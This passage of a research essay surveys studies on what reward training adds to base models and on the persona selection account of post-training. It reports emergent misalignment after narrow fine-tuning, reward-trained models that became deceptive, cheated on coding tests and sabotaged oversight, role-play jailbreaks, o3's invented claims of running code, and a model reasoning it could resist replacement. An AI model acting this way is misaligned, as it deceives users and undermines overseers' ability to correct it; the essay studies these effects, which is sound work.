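| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH-500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

On MATH-500, power sampling gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B 87% of the improvement that GRPO gave it, and lowering the temperature alone gave 67%. Power sampling also kept the base model's variety. With many attempts, it did as well as the base model, while the GRPO model's score leveled off.

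The programming results are less impressive than they look, because the GRPO models had trained only on math. The GRPO version of Phi-3.5-mini is a poor comparison in any case, since training barely helped it on math and badly damaged its programming. (Phi-3.5-mini had also been through general post-training, so it isn't a base model.)

The Qwen results are better evidence than pass@k that the ability was already there, because the program had to return one answer without access to the correct one. But they depend on likely text also being good text, which holds for problems like those in the training data and may not hold for problems nobody has solved. Later work has not yet tested this much further. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026), which refines the method, uses the same three models and three of the same benchmarks.

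### Guidance from the trained model

A third approach leaves the base model's weights unchanged and gives the model hints from a reward-trained model. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) worked with "thinking" models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

The researchers first trained a sparse autoencoder on the thinking model's internal activity as it reasoned. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks activity down into a limited set of recurring patterns. This yielded 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step, such as checking an intermediate result. For each kind, the researchers found a direction that makes the base model take such a step when it is added to the model's activity.

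The base model then wrote the solution. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the program checked which kind of step the thinking model was taking and pushed the base model toward that kind of step. Venhoff and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the two models this closed.

Four of the thinking models had learned by reward alone, starting from a base model. For these, guiding the base models on only 5–12% of tokens closed about 76% of the gap on average. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, guidance raised the 32-billion-parameter base model's score from 69.5% to 95.5%, compared with 97.2% for its thinking version. Four other thinking models had learned by imitating DeepSeek R1's written reasoning, and for those, guidance closed only 11% of the gap.

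In tests on two of the reward-trained pairs, choosing the kind of step at random closed between 20% and 28% of the gap, down from about 77%. Pushing the base model in random directions made it perform worse than it did with no guidance.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reward mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform, while imitating a stronger model teaches it new ones. Yue and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a different method. A 7-billion-parameter model that had imitated R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts per problem ($k$) they tried. In these experiments, new skills came more from imitation than from reward, although the imitated model had itself learned partly by reward.

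One weakness of the 76% figure is that the thinking model ran throughout and controlled when and how to intervene. Knowing when to check a result may be much of what it takes to reason well. For the 7- and 32-billion-parameter pairs, guidance also closed around 90% of the gap on grade-school problems but only 49–60% on harder competition problems. The reconstruction therefore missed some of what reward taught the thinking models. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low figure for the imitators might also reflect a failure to find the right directions.

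### Rewards that carry no information

If reward training mostly brings out existing habits, a bad reward might work nearly as well as a good one. In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards. The model's MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026).

A random reward carries no information about which answers are right. But the kind of answer a model gives most often also receives most of the rewards. If training then makes the model more consistent, and its usual approach is a good one, its score goes up. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise finds that updates under random rewards mainly change how concentrated a model's probabilities are.

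Memorization may also explain why random and incorrect rewards improve Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, the model could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so for only 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore repeated the experiment on newly created calculation problems, and only correct rewards produced steady improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random and incorrect rewards cause the model to retrieve memorized answers.

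Memorization can't be the whole explanation, since *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that a Llama model also gained from useless rewards, though only on two kinds of logic puzzle. The prompts also matter. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that training an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens had a very different outcome when instructions for solving a math problem accompanied the strings.

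Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, compared narrow and broad sets of prompts. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved at math when trained with random rewards on 100 math prompts. When trained the same way on 10,000 varied prompts from real conversations, it improved very little on one math benchmark and got worse on another. A second model, OLMo 3, fell from 86% to about 32% on GSM8K after training with random rewards on 100 math prompts. The two sets differed in size as well as variety, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of breadth, but it does show that random rewards help only in special circumstances.

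These results weaken some of the evidence for both sides. Reward may have contributed little to a Qwen2.5 model's gain on MATH-500. And if a model gives a memorized answer once in a thousand samples, it looks as though it has a hidden ability to solve the problem. Memorization is a less likely explanation for Yue and colleagues' programming results, because many of their test problems date from late 2024 or early 2025.

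### Gains beyond what the base model could sample

AlphaZero shows that reward can build great skill from scratch, so any limit on reward training must come from how developers apply it to language models. Yue and colleagues point out that language allows vastly more possible actions than a board game. Reward training therefore relies on pretraining to make sensible answers likely, but pretraining also makes the model unlikely to try anything else. They expected that better exploration, larger training runs or longer interaction with an environment might overcome the limit.

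Some experiments find larger gains. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for over 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. The trained model beat its starting model even at large $k$, including on some tasks that the starting model never solved. On the new calculation problems in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, training with correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score above the original model's best of 16 attempts.

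Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward can teach a model to combine skills. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes how Yuan's team first trained models on separate functions, such as $f$ and $g$, without ever showing them $f(g(x))$. Reward training then taught the models to combine the functions, and the models could use what they had learned in new settings. This result is hard to describe as reweighting, although the models had learned the separate functions in earlier training.

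The order of training may also matter. Qu, Bansal and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to models partway through pretraining, and scores rose at large $k$ as well as at $k=1$. When they trained on example answers first, the reward stage mostly concentrated the model on answers it already favored. Many of the models in these debates have had that kind of training, so some of the narrowing attributed to reward may depend on the earlier training.

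The formula for the KL-penalized optimum doesn't rule out such gains, because it describes each prompt separately. In a real network, rewarding a method on easy problems can make it more likely on hard problems where the model never succeeded. Pass@k on the hard problems would then rise from zero, even though all the rewarded solutions were already familiar to the model.

### Whether the first success is within reach

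Qu thinks that whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities depends on what the base model can already do. She proposes measuring how often the model produces a complete solution within a realistic number of attempts, and how reliably it carries out each step when told to.

If a model knows the steps of a solution and can combine them, reward should make its existing solutions more common. If it knows the steps but almost never completes a solution, it has to learn to combine them. If it lacks some of the steps, it probably needs other training first.

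To test this, Qu used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 41728 into 17284 and then 47284. Each test problem combined two to four operations, including both kinds. Qu prepared three small models in several ways, then gave all of them the same reward training, which rewarded only fully correct solutions. The table gives some of the results on new problems.

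| Training on examples | Model | 1 attempt, before → after reward | 64 attempts, before → after reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both operations, separately | Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, separately | Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 50.0% |
| Same, plus 100 combinations | Qwen3-1.7B | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| Same, plus 300 combinations | Qwen3-1.7B | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |
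| Moving digits only, plus 300 combinations | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.3% → 17.2% | 3.3% → 37.6% |

Qwen3-1.7B could perform both operations perfectly, but it could not combine them until it was trained on some examples of combinations. After 100 examples it succeeded occasionally, and training with reward then raised its score even when it was allowed 64 attempts. After 300 examples it was already good at the task, and most of the further gain from reward was in its score on a single attempt ($k=1$).

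Gemma, an apparent exception, solved no test problems before reward training and nearly half of them afterwards. Qu checked the training logs and found that Gemma had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries. Those few successes were enough for it to learn a method that worked on other problems. This supports both sides of the debate, because reward training depended on some earlier successes but also produced solutions that hadn't appeared in 64 samples from the earlier model.

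The second measurement was less useful. After training on only one operation plus 300 combinations, Qwen3-1.7B never performed the other operation correctly on its own, but it did use it correctly within some complete solutions. Qu acknowledges that measuring individual steps hasn't been shown to improve predictions beyond measuring complete solutions. The tasks are also artificial, with only two known operations, and real reasoning is much harder to divide into steps.

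Clay and colleagues agree that a model needs some initial successes to learn when only complete success earns a reward. They rewarded models for writing a particular movie quote. Qwen2-7B, which produced the quote 3.5% of the time before training, reached 99.9%. Qwen3-1.7B went from 0.5% to 10%, and Qwen3-8B, which never produced it in 10,000 samples, stayed at zero.

They argue that a dense reward, which gives partial credit for progress, removes this limit. When they rewarded Qwen3-1.7B for getting closer to the quote, its success rate reached nearly 50%. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one AIME problem. Its success rate rose from 3.9% to 10.2% when only the right answer earned credit, and to 92.2% when another language model gave credit for reaching any of five steps toward the solution.

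This large difference isn't good evidence that reward created a new ability. A model that succeeds 3.9% of the time has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts (pass@128). Clay and colleagues had also trained a version to avoid the right answer, which reduced its success rate to zero. With the dense reward, that version earned more partial credit, but its success rate stayed at zero. The five steps also came from a known solution, so the reward contained information about how to solve the problem. The experiment shows that a better reward can make learning much faster, at least on the problem used for training.

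### Changes inside the model

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tracked a model's internal patterns during reward training. They trained one sparse autoencoder on activations from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and its later checkpoints, so they could measure the same patterns at 13 points in training.

The changes were small and mostly close to the output. Patterns for arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the start of a new step became stronger, while patterns for the people, objects and units in a problem became weaker. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

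Du and colleagues scored each answer in two ways to separate better reasoning from better formatting. The strict score required the correct number inside a special marker, as the reward did, and the lenient score required only the correct number. In a short training run, the strict score rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, while the lenient score rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. In one example, the original model worked out that the answer was 7 but left out the marker. Adding the strengthened patterns to the original model's activity raised its strict score to 19.2%, about as much as training had.

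Estimates of how much reward training adds vary widely, partly because the base model's score depends on its prompt and sampling settings. Yue and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-7B at 34.5% on MATH-500 before GRPO and 74.4% afterwards, a gain of 40 points. Karan and Du used a better prompt and measured the same base model at 49.8%, or 62.8% when sampling at low temperature. Their GRPO version scored 74.0%, 11 points above the low-temperature score.

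Longer training did improve reasoning. Another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate raised the lenient score from 30.0% to 40.8%. Du and colleagues also found a group of patterns that the model's arithmetic depended on. Removing them from the trained model lowered its lenient GSM8K score from 35.8% to 24.2%, but strengthening them in the original model recovered only six points of a 34-point gain. The patterns stayed active throughout a solution in the trained model but faded in the original.

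A few worked examples in the prompt raised a base model's GSM8K score from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost equal to the reward-trained model's 76.0%. On MATH-500, the same approach raised the base model's score only from 36.0% to 45.2%, well short of the trained model's 61.4%. Prompting seems to have matched nearly all of the gain from reward training on easy problems, but much less of it on hard ones.

Du and colleagues also examined 29 grade-school problems that a related base model got wrong when giving its most likely answer but solved after reward training. The base model solved each of them within 64 tries. But 23.5% of its individual tries were correct, so these problems were not very hard for it even before reward training.

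### From small models to the largest training runs

Nearly all of these models have between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, and most of the training runs were short by industrial standards. The companies with the strongest models don't release the base versions, so outsiders can't measure their pass@k. Reward training now takes a much larger share of computation than it did for DeepSeek R1, and more of it involves agents that act over many steps.

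It is hard to say how larger models and longer training would change the results. A larger base model can probably do more before reward training. Venhoff and colleagues found that guidance closed more of the gap for larger imitators of R1, presumably because larger base models could already use more of the teacher's methods. But Du and colleagues saw reasoning improve with longer training, and on long tasks a base model's chance of complete success becomes too small to measure. More training narrowed the range of problems the model could solve in Yue and colleagues' experiments but widened it in *ProRL*. Differences in tasks and methods could explain this, and nobody has published a comparison at the largest scale that would settle it.

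The base model is also an imperfect stand-in for human text. Developers increasingly add worked reasoning to the later part of pretraining, which Qu recommends as preparation for reward training, and much of that reasoning can come from earlier models that learned by reward. If a 2026 base model solves a hard problem once in a thousand tries, it had that ability before its own reward training, but the ability may come partly from another model's reward training.

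## Experiments on whether fine-tuning selects among learned personas

If reward training mostly brings out abilities that a base model already has, post-training may shape a model's character in much the same way. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic call this idea the persona selection model. In their account, pretraining teaches a network to write as a vast range of people, fictional characters and AI systems, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Users of Claude mainly talk to this character, so the best way to predict Claude's behavior is to ask what the character would do.

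Each training example counts as evidence about the Assistant, as in the earlier example of the careful and careless programmers. Training leaves a range of possible Assistants, which the conversation narrows further. The account allows for new skills, such as using Anthropic's format for calling tools. No one in the pretraining text knows this format, so post-training teaches the network both the format and that the Assistant knows it. The account's main prediction is that a model trained to do one odd thing will become more like the sort of character who would do it.

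### Broad effects of narrow training

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws the users hadn't asked for and weren't warned about. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

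Marks and colleagues explain the result by arguing that someone who slips vulnerabilities into other people's code is more likely than most to be malicious or sarcastic in general. The same pattern appears when no malice is involved. A model trained to use archaic bird names answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, and wrote that the United States has 38 states.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that insecure code is only one of many causes of emergent misalignment. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct and incorrect answers. Training on the incorrect answers in any one subject made the model broadly misaligned, but training on the correct ones didn't. After training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested that a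 user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones.

Reward can cause the same change without any bad examples to imitate. Wang and colleagues trained versions of the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers. A reward is a single number that doesn't describe any character, yet the models became broadly misaligned. They sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were taking on a "bad boy" persona, or that of DAN, a character from a well-known jailbreak. This suggests the network could already write as such a character and the reward only made the character more likely.

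Training models to cheat on real coding problems had a narrower effect. Wang and colleagues found that these models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but scored 0% on their test of broad misalignment.

### The same code, on request

If training examples work as evidence about a character, flawed code should matter less when the user has asked for it. Betley and colleagues trained a model on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes, and the model showed no emergent misalignment on their tests. In the earlier example, suppose a careful programmer supplies insecure code 95% of the time when asked, and a careless one 98% of the time. A single example then raises the probability of a careless Assistant from 1% to only 1.03%, whereas an unrequested flaw raised it to 34%.

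Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, turned this into a general method. Before each training example, they add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, then leave it out when they test the model. In a simple case, they trained GPT-4.1 on math answers written in capitalized Spanish. When the added instruction was "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered other questions in English, though often in capitals. They then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including the insecure code. The broad misalignment almost disappeared, but the models still learned the narrow behavior in each dataset.

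The instruction has to describe the trait. One that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked, but a nearly identical one without that mention did not.

Tan and colleagues explain the method without referring to characters. They suggest that training changes a model's general behavior less when the prompt already makes the bad answer likely. But one of their experiments suggests that what a model has learned about particular characters also matters. They taught a small model that someone called Alice writes in capitals and someone called Bob writes in Spanish, then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals. Putting "You are Bob." before the examples kept the model from picking up Spanish about as well as a direct instruction did. "You are Alice." was much less effective at keeping it from picking up capitals, and it isn't clear why.

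Inoculation may also hide a bad character instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models became misaligned again when a new prompt resembled the instruction from training, even if it had the opposite meaning. Tan and colleagues had seen this with the prompt "You write secure code". Asking for secure code doesn't suggest bad character, so the network must have tied the bad behavior partly to the form of the prompt. The persona account allows for different Assistants in different contexts, but it doesn't explain why this context would produce a malicious one.

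Models trained on bad data diluted with good data can also still give misaligned answers when a prompt resembles the bad data. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation, it gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of their standard questions. The rate was 22.3% when the prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string. Another model learned from a mixture of poisonous recipes for fish and safe recipes for other food. It gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip, and never to one bored on a road trip.

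If fine-tuning were literal Bayesian learning, a bad character would be much harder to remove than it seems to be. With the probabilities from the earlier example, 6,000 unrequested flaws give nearly 34,000 bits of evidence that the Assistant is careless, and 120 pieces of secure code give only about 118 bits of evidence against it. Yet when Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on about that much secure code, its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%. Training evidently gives more weight to recent examples, whereas under Bayes' rule their order makes no difference. Marks and colleagues themselves think that treating fine-tuning as literal conditioning is too strong.

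Some of this recovery may be superficial. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The models passed the standard tests but still gave misaligned answers to prompts that looked like code.

### Characters inside the network

Wang and colleagues also looked for the bad character in GPT-4o's internal activity. They trained a sparse autoencoder on this activity as the model processed pretraining text. They picked the 1,000 of the autoencoder's 2.1 million patterns that strengthened most in misaligned versions of the model, then added each one to the original model's activity to see its effect.

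The most powerful pattern, called the toxic persona, responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to a normal GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. Its growth perfectly separated the misaligned models from the normal ones. It also gave an early warning, since it had grown substantially in models whose training data was only 5% bad and that still gave no misaligned answers. Several of the other powerful patterns relate to sarcasm.

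In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar patterns in four open models. Strengthening a single pattern made up to 62% of a normal model's answers misaligned. When they searched a million web documents for text connected with these patterns, they kept finding stories about villains and domination.

Chen and colleagues developed a simpler method in 2025, which Lambert describes. It starts from a short description of a trait, such as "evil", and compares the model's activity when it shows the trait with its activity when it doesn't. The difference between the two averages is a persona vector:

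$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without trait}}$$

Adding a multiple of $v$ to the model's activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting one weakens it. Marks and colleagues point out that prompts and fine-tuning change a model's character through the same vectors. This is expected if fine-tuning does permanently what a prompt does for one conversation. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors from early in pretraining still steer the same traits in the finished model.

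Base models also seem to contain precursors of the Assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models answer questions in 275 roles and recorded their average activity in each role. The roles differed most along a line from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to reviewers and consultants. The models' ordinary answers lay close to the consultants' end, so Lu and colleagues defined an Assistant axis pointing from the average role to the default Assistant.

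They then pushed two base models toward the Assistant end of the axis and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". The models wrote as therapists or consultants more often and mentioned a religious purpose less often. Since nobody had trained these models to be assistants, the axis must partly represent helpful kinds of people the models had learned about from ordinary text.

Post-training keeps models only loosely near the Assistant end of the axis. When Lu and colleagues told the three models to play characters likely to go along with harmful requests, the models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with at most 4.5% without a role. The models also drifted away from the Assistant end in simulated conversations about a user's emotional problems or the nature of AI, but stayed near it when helping with code. In two of the models, keeping activity along the axis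 from falling below a typical value cut harmful answers to the role-playing prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability.

These methods may be better at finding patterns from pretraining than patterns added by fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues' autoencoder, for example, learned its patterns from pretraining text. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this bias and cite studies that did find patterns specific to post-trained models, although in one study these were less than 1% of the total. Some of these post-training patterns are involved in refusing requests or answering questions about the model's emotions.

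### Changing the pretraining text

A more direct test is to change the characters in the pretraining text and see whether the Assistant changes too. Tice and colleagues did this with four 6.9-billion-parameter models. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles and science fiction, in which AIs in high-stakes situations behave badly for one model and well for the other.

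The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it dilemmas with two options, one of them misaligned. The table shows how often the models chose that option.

| Pretraining text | Dilemmas covered by the synthetic documents | Other dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad AIs added | 51% | 40% |
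| Documents about good AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The other dilemmas are the fairer test, because the researchers generated thousands of documents for each dilemma in the first set. On these other dilemmas, extra documents about bad AIs made no difference, but extra documents about good AIs helped a lot. Removing the existing discussion of AI also helped, which suggests that what people already write about AI makes models somewhat worse.

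Much of the effect lasted after all four models went through the same post-training. Tice and colleagues then instructed the models to be helpful, harmless and honest and tested them again on the first set. The model trained on text about good AIs chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

Other results don't fit the simple idea that models behave like the AIs described in their training data. After post-training, the model that had been trained on extra documents about bad AIs chose misaligned options less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behavior may be easier to train away if a model's earlier training data contained more of it. Training on documents about good AIs also didn't protect against emergent misalignment. The tests had models choose between two written options, which is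 limited evidence of what they would do as agents with real tools.

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues put the desired character into the pretraining text. They inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of the documents, both harmful and harmless. Each comment reacts to the preceding text as a character who follows a written constitution would. A special marker came before every comment, and the same marker later introduced the assistant's turns in chat. The largest models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens, and the comments added about half a percent.

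The timing of the comments had a large effect on the models' values. On moral dilemmas that the training didn't target, models that read the comments throughout pretraining chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than models that read them only at the end. The models that read them only at the end did no better on these dilemmas than models that read no comments. In smaller models trained on less text, the advantage of starting early was only about four points. For resisting jailbreaks, late comments worked at least as well as early ones.

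Tice and colleagues had found that documents added in the last tenth of training, or even the last hundredth, gave most of the benefit. The experiments were different in many ways, so it is hard to say why their results differ. Perhaps Tice and colleagues' documents described situations close to those in the test, and such specific lessons are easier to teach late than general values.

The improvement on the dilemmas also depended on what Minder and colleagues call persona binding. The models improved only when the example answers in post-training expressed the same character as the comments. To test whether the assistant was drawing on pretraining, they removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. Models whose pretraining included the article still cited it about a fifth as often as before, while the others never cited it.

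Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training can't install values that a model didn't learn in pretraining. Their experiments don't support such a strong claim, because their post-training consisted of training on 300,000 example answers, without reinforcement learning. They list as an open problem whether persona binding survives reinforcement learning.

### The coin-flip test

One of Marks and colleagues' own experiments is hard to explain if a post-trained model is a neutral predictor and only the Assistant has preferences. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads meant calculating the chance of rolling a total of 7 with two dice, one of Claude's most preferred tasks according to Anthropic's measurements. Tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply, one of its least preferred.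 The message stopped just before the result of the flip.

Nobody can control a fair coin, so a good predictor should give heads and tails about the same probability. Claude continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Marks and colleagues then tried 50 versions, pairing each of five preferred tasks with each of five disliked ones and swapping which side of the coin led to which task. Claude gave the preferred outcomes much higher probabilities overall, while its base model typically stayed near 50%.

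Claude was writing the user's words, so the Assistant's preferences had affected text that wasn't the Assistant's. Something similar happens when Claude Sonnet 4.5 receives the start of a document that gives instructions for making anthrax and has no user or assistant in it. A neutral predictor would sometimes continue the instructions, but Claude always changes the subject.

The coin-flip result might reflect a trained habit of steering away from harmful text rather than a preference about the coin, because the disliked task in this example is also dangerous. A version with two harmless tasks, one of them tedious, would help distinguish the two explanations.

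In more ordinary cases, post-trained models behave much like base models when the input lacks the usual chat format. Given only the words "Please write me a poem about cats", Claude Opus 4.6 treated them as part of a data file and wrote the rest of the file. If the network had strong goals of its own, one might expect to see more of them in such text.

### Where an assistant's goals might come from

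Marks and colleagues compare several views of what drives an AI assistant when it pursues a goal. In what they call the operating system view, all the goals belong to the Assistant and the other characters, and the network runs these characters as neutrally as a computer runs a program. This view can explain the coin flip as leakage, in which training that strengthens the Assistant's traits also strengthens them in other characters, including the user.

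The shoggoth view, named after a tentacled monster from horror fiction, is at the other extreme. It holds that the network has goals of its own and plays the Assistant as a mask. On this view, the coin flip shows that the network has acquired preferences similar to the Assistant's.

The router view lies in between. A simple mechanism chooses which character to write as, and the choice can serve a goal that none of the characters has. If developers reward a model for keeping users engaged, it might learn to switch characters whenever a user seems bored. Marks and colleagues also imagine a model that can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. If training rewards the model for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it could switch to Bob when the subject comes up, which would deceive users even though neither character lies.

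A story can also lead to bad behavior that no character intends. For example, a network might write the Assistant as the hero of a novel who starts out helpful and becomes corrupt. This resembles the earlier argument about takeover stories.

These views have different implications as reward training grows. If all the goals belong to characters, more reward training will change what the Assistant is like, but its misbehavior should still resemble that of people or fictional AIs, and researchers should be able to detect it with tools such as persona vectors. On the router view, the system's hidden goals should closely follow what developers rewarded and may not carry over to very different situations. Researchers who examine the characters one at a time could miss these goals, because every answer would sound like a normal character. On the shoggoth view, a model might suddenly act in ways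 that fit no character, especially in unfamiliar situations, and researchers could not have predicted this from what they knew about the Assistant.

Marks and colleagues expect that much larger amounts of reward training will create more opportunities for a model to develop goals that don't belong to any character it portrays. But unlike AlphaZero, which had no characters to draw on, a language model already has mechanisms for writing as people who pursue goals, and adapting them is probably easier than building new ones. This should hold as long as a humanlike character could plausibly do the training tasks. It is less likely to hold for a model that directly controls hundreds of factories or works mainly from industrial sensor data.

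Reward training grew a lot in 2025. Marks and colleagues, who already favored the persona account, had the impression that the account did not become less useful for predicting what assistants do, but they did not measure this. The o3-mini experiments are better evidence that reward can work through characters. However, they rewarded answers to questions, and rewarding long tasks with real tools might have a different effect.

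### A self-image without a model in fiction

People have some idea of who they are, see how they actually behave, and can ask whether the two fit. Describing this as a choice among ready-made personalities would leave out most of the process. A language model that reads about itself and reasons about its situation could revise its self-image in a similar way, so "selection" from a fixed set of characters may not describe how that self-image forms.

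The Assistant's situation also raises questions that human characters never face. When a model writes "I", the word could refer to the network's weights, the Assistant, a single conversation or a whole family of models. The answer could affect how the model behaves. A model that identifies with its weights has much more reason to resist being replaced by a newer version than one that identifies with a character the newer version will share. A humanlike self-image might also be unstable, because it fits badly with being copied, paused or returned to an earlier point in a conversation.

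Marks and colleagues accept part of this. They describe post-training as refining a character as well as selecting one, and they note that some desirable traits, such as being comfortable with lacking lasting memory, are rare in fiction. They see Anthropic's constitution for Claude as partly an attempt to create a new kind of character. But the more of the Assistant's character is new, the less developers can predict about it from the people and stories in the pretraining text, and much of the account's usefulness comes from such predictions.

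### Traits that come in bundles

If a system learned from people, training it to have one trait can also give it other traits that go with that one in text. Changing a planner's goal doesn't have this effect. The associations can be hard to foresee. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that express unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it became somewhat misaligned. Someone checking the data for harmful content would have had no reason to remove those answers.

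Marks and colleagues warn that ordinary product decisions could have similar side effects. For example, a company might train its assistant to keep its instructions confidential by claiming not to know them. They predict that training the Assistant to tell this lie would make it more willing to lie about other things. They recommend training it to say that it can't reveal the instructions. Bundling can also help developers, as when training on correct health advice undid most of the effect of training on insecure code.

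The bundles also include what people write about AI. Marks and colleagues started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with a private thought about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model continued with making paperclips. They find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training would have encouraged that goal. The model probably picked it up from warnings about AI takeover, in which a paperclip-making AI is a standard example.

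In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding documents about well-behaved AIs worked much better than removing discussion of AI. Many of those documents describe an AI that considers a harmful option and rejects it, so the result doesn't imply that people should stop writing about the dangers. Developers have less control over the growing amount of text by and about existing assistants, which Marks and colleagues think already influences the characters of newer ones. A flaw in one company's popular assistant could therefore reappear in other companies' models.

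## What the newest models show about imitation and its limits

The experiments on personas and reward mostly changed one stage of training and compared the results. A released model has been through every stage, and its developer rarely releases the versions in between, so outside researchers can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of reward by observing it. They can still find behavior that one of the two alone would be unlikely to produce.

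### Human slips

Some of the best-known signs of imitation come from models released in 2025. Marks and colleagues report that a Claude model running a vending machine business promised to deliver products "in person" and said it was wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. It also described making mistakes on this imaginary laptop, such as miscopying a number that had wrapped onto a second line.

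A predictor of people would naturally mention clothes or a laptop, since shopkeepers wear clothes and programmers own laptops. It is hard to think of a reward that would favor mentioning a red tie. But reward could have contributed to the models making false claims at all. Raters may like a reassuring promise, and a grader that checks only o3's final answer can't penalize an invented story about how o3 got it. Reward would then help explain why o3 invents a story, with imitation supplying details such as the laptop.

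Claude Opus 4's claim to have a secret goal of making paperclips is weaker evidence, because the researchers had begun its reasoning with words that called for a secret goal. After naming the goal, the model reasoned that nobody could detect the goal unless it brought it up, then gave an ordinary, harmless answer. The model was much more likely drawing on warnings about AI takeover than revealing a real goal.

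Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. Rewarding good play should discourage panic, so the model probably learned it from text about people under stress. This inference doesn't hold if its reward training never covered anything similar.

Human-like traits also turn up in systems built to find results. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has a language model propose programs and keeps those that score well. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), mathematicians tried it on 67 problems and slightly improved the best known solution to 23 of them. It worked better when they told it "You can do this", and they don't know why. Perhaps good work often follows encouragement in human text, or perhaps post-training taught the model to respond to encouragement with longer attempts.

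These are anecdotes, and people share the funny ones. They don't show how common such slips are or whether they will last as reward training grows.

### Proofs that people had not found

tailcalled expected an imitator to match the best people in every field but not to go far beyond them. Byrnes thinks a language model could go much further only by gaining the full powers of consequentialism. The mathematics of autumn 2026 bears on both claims.

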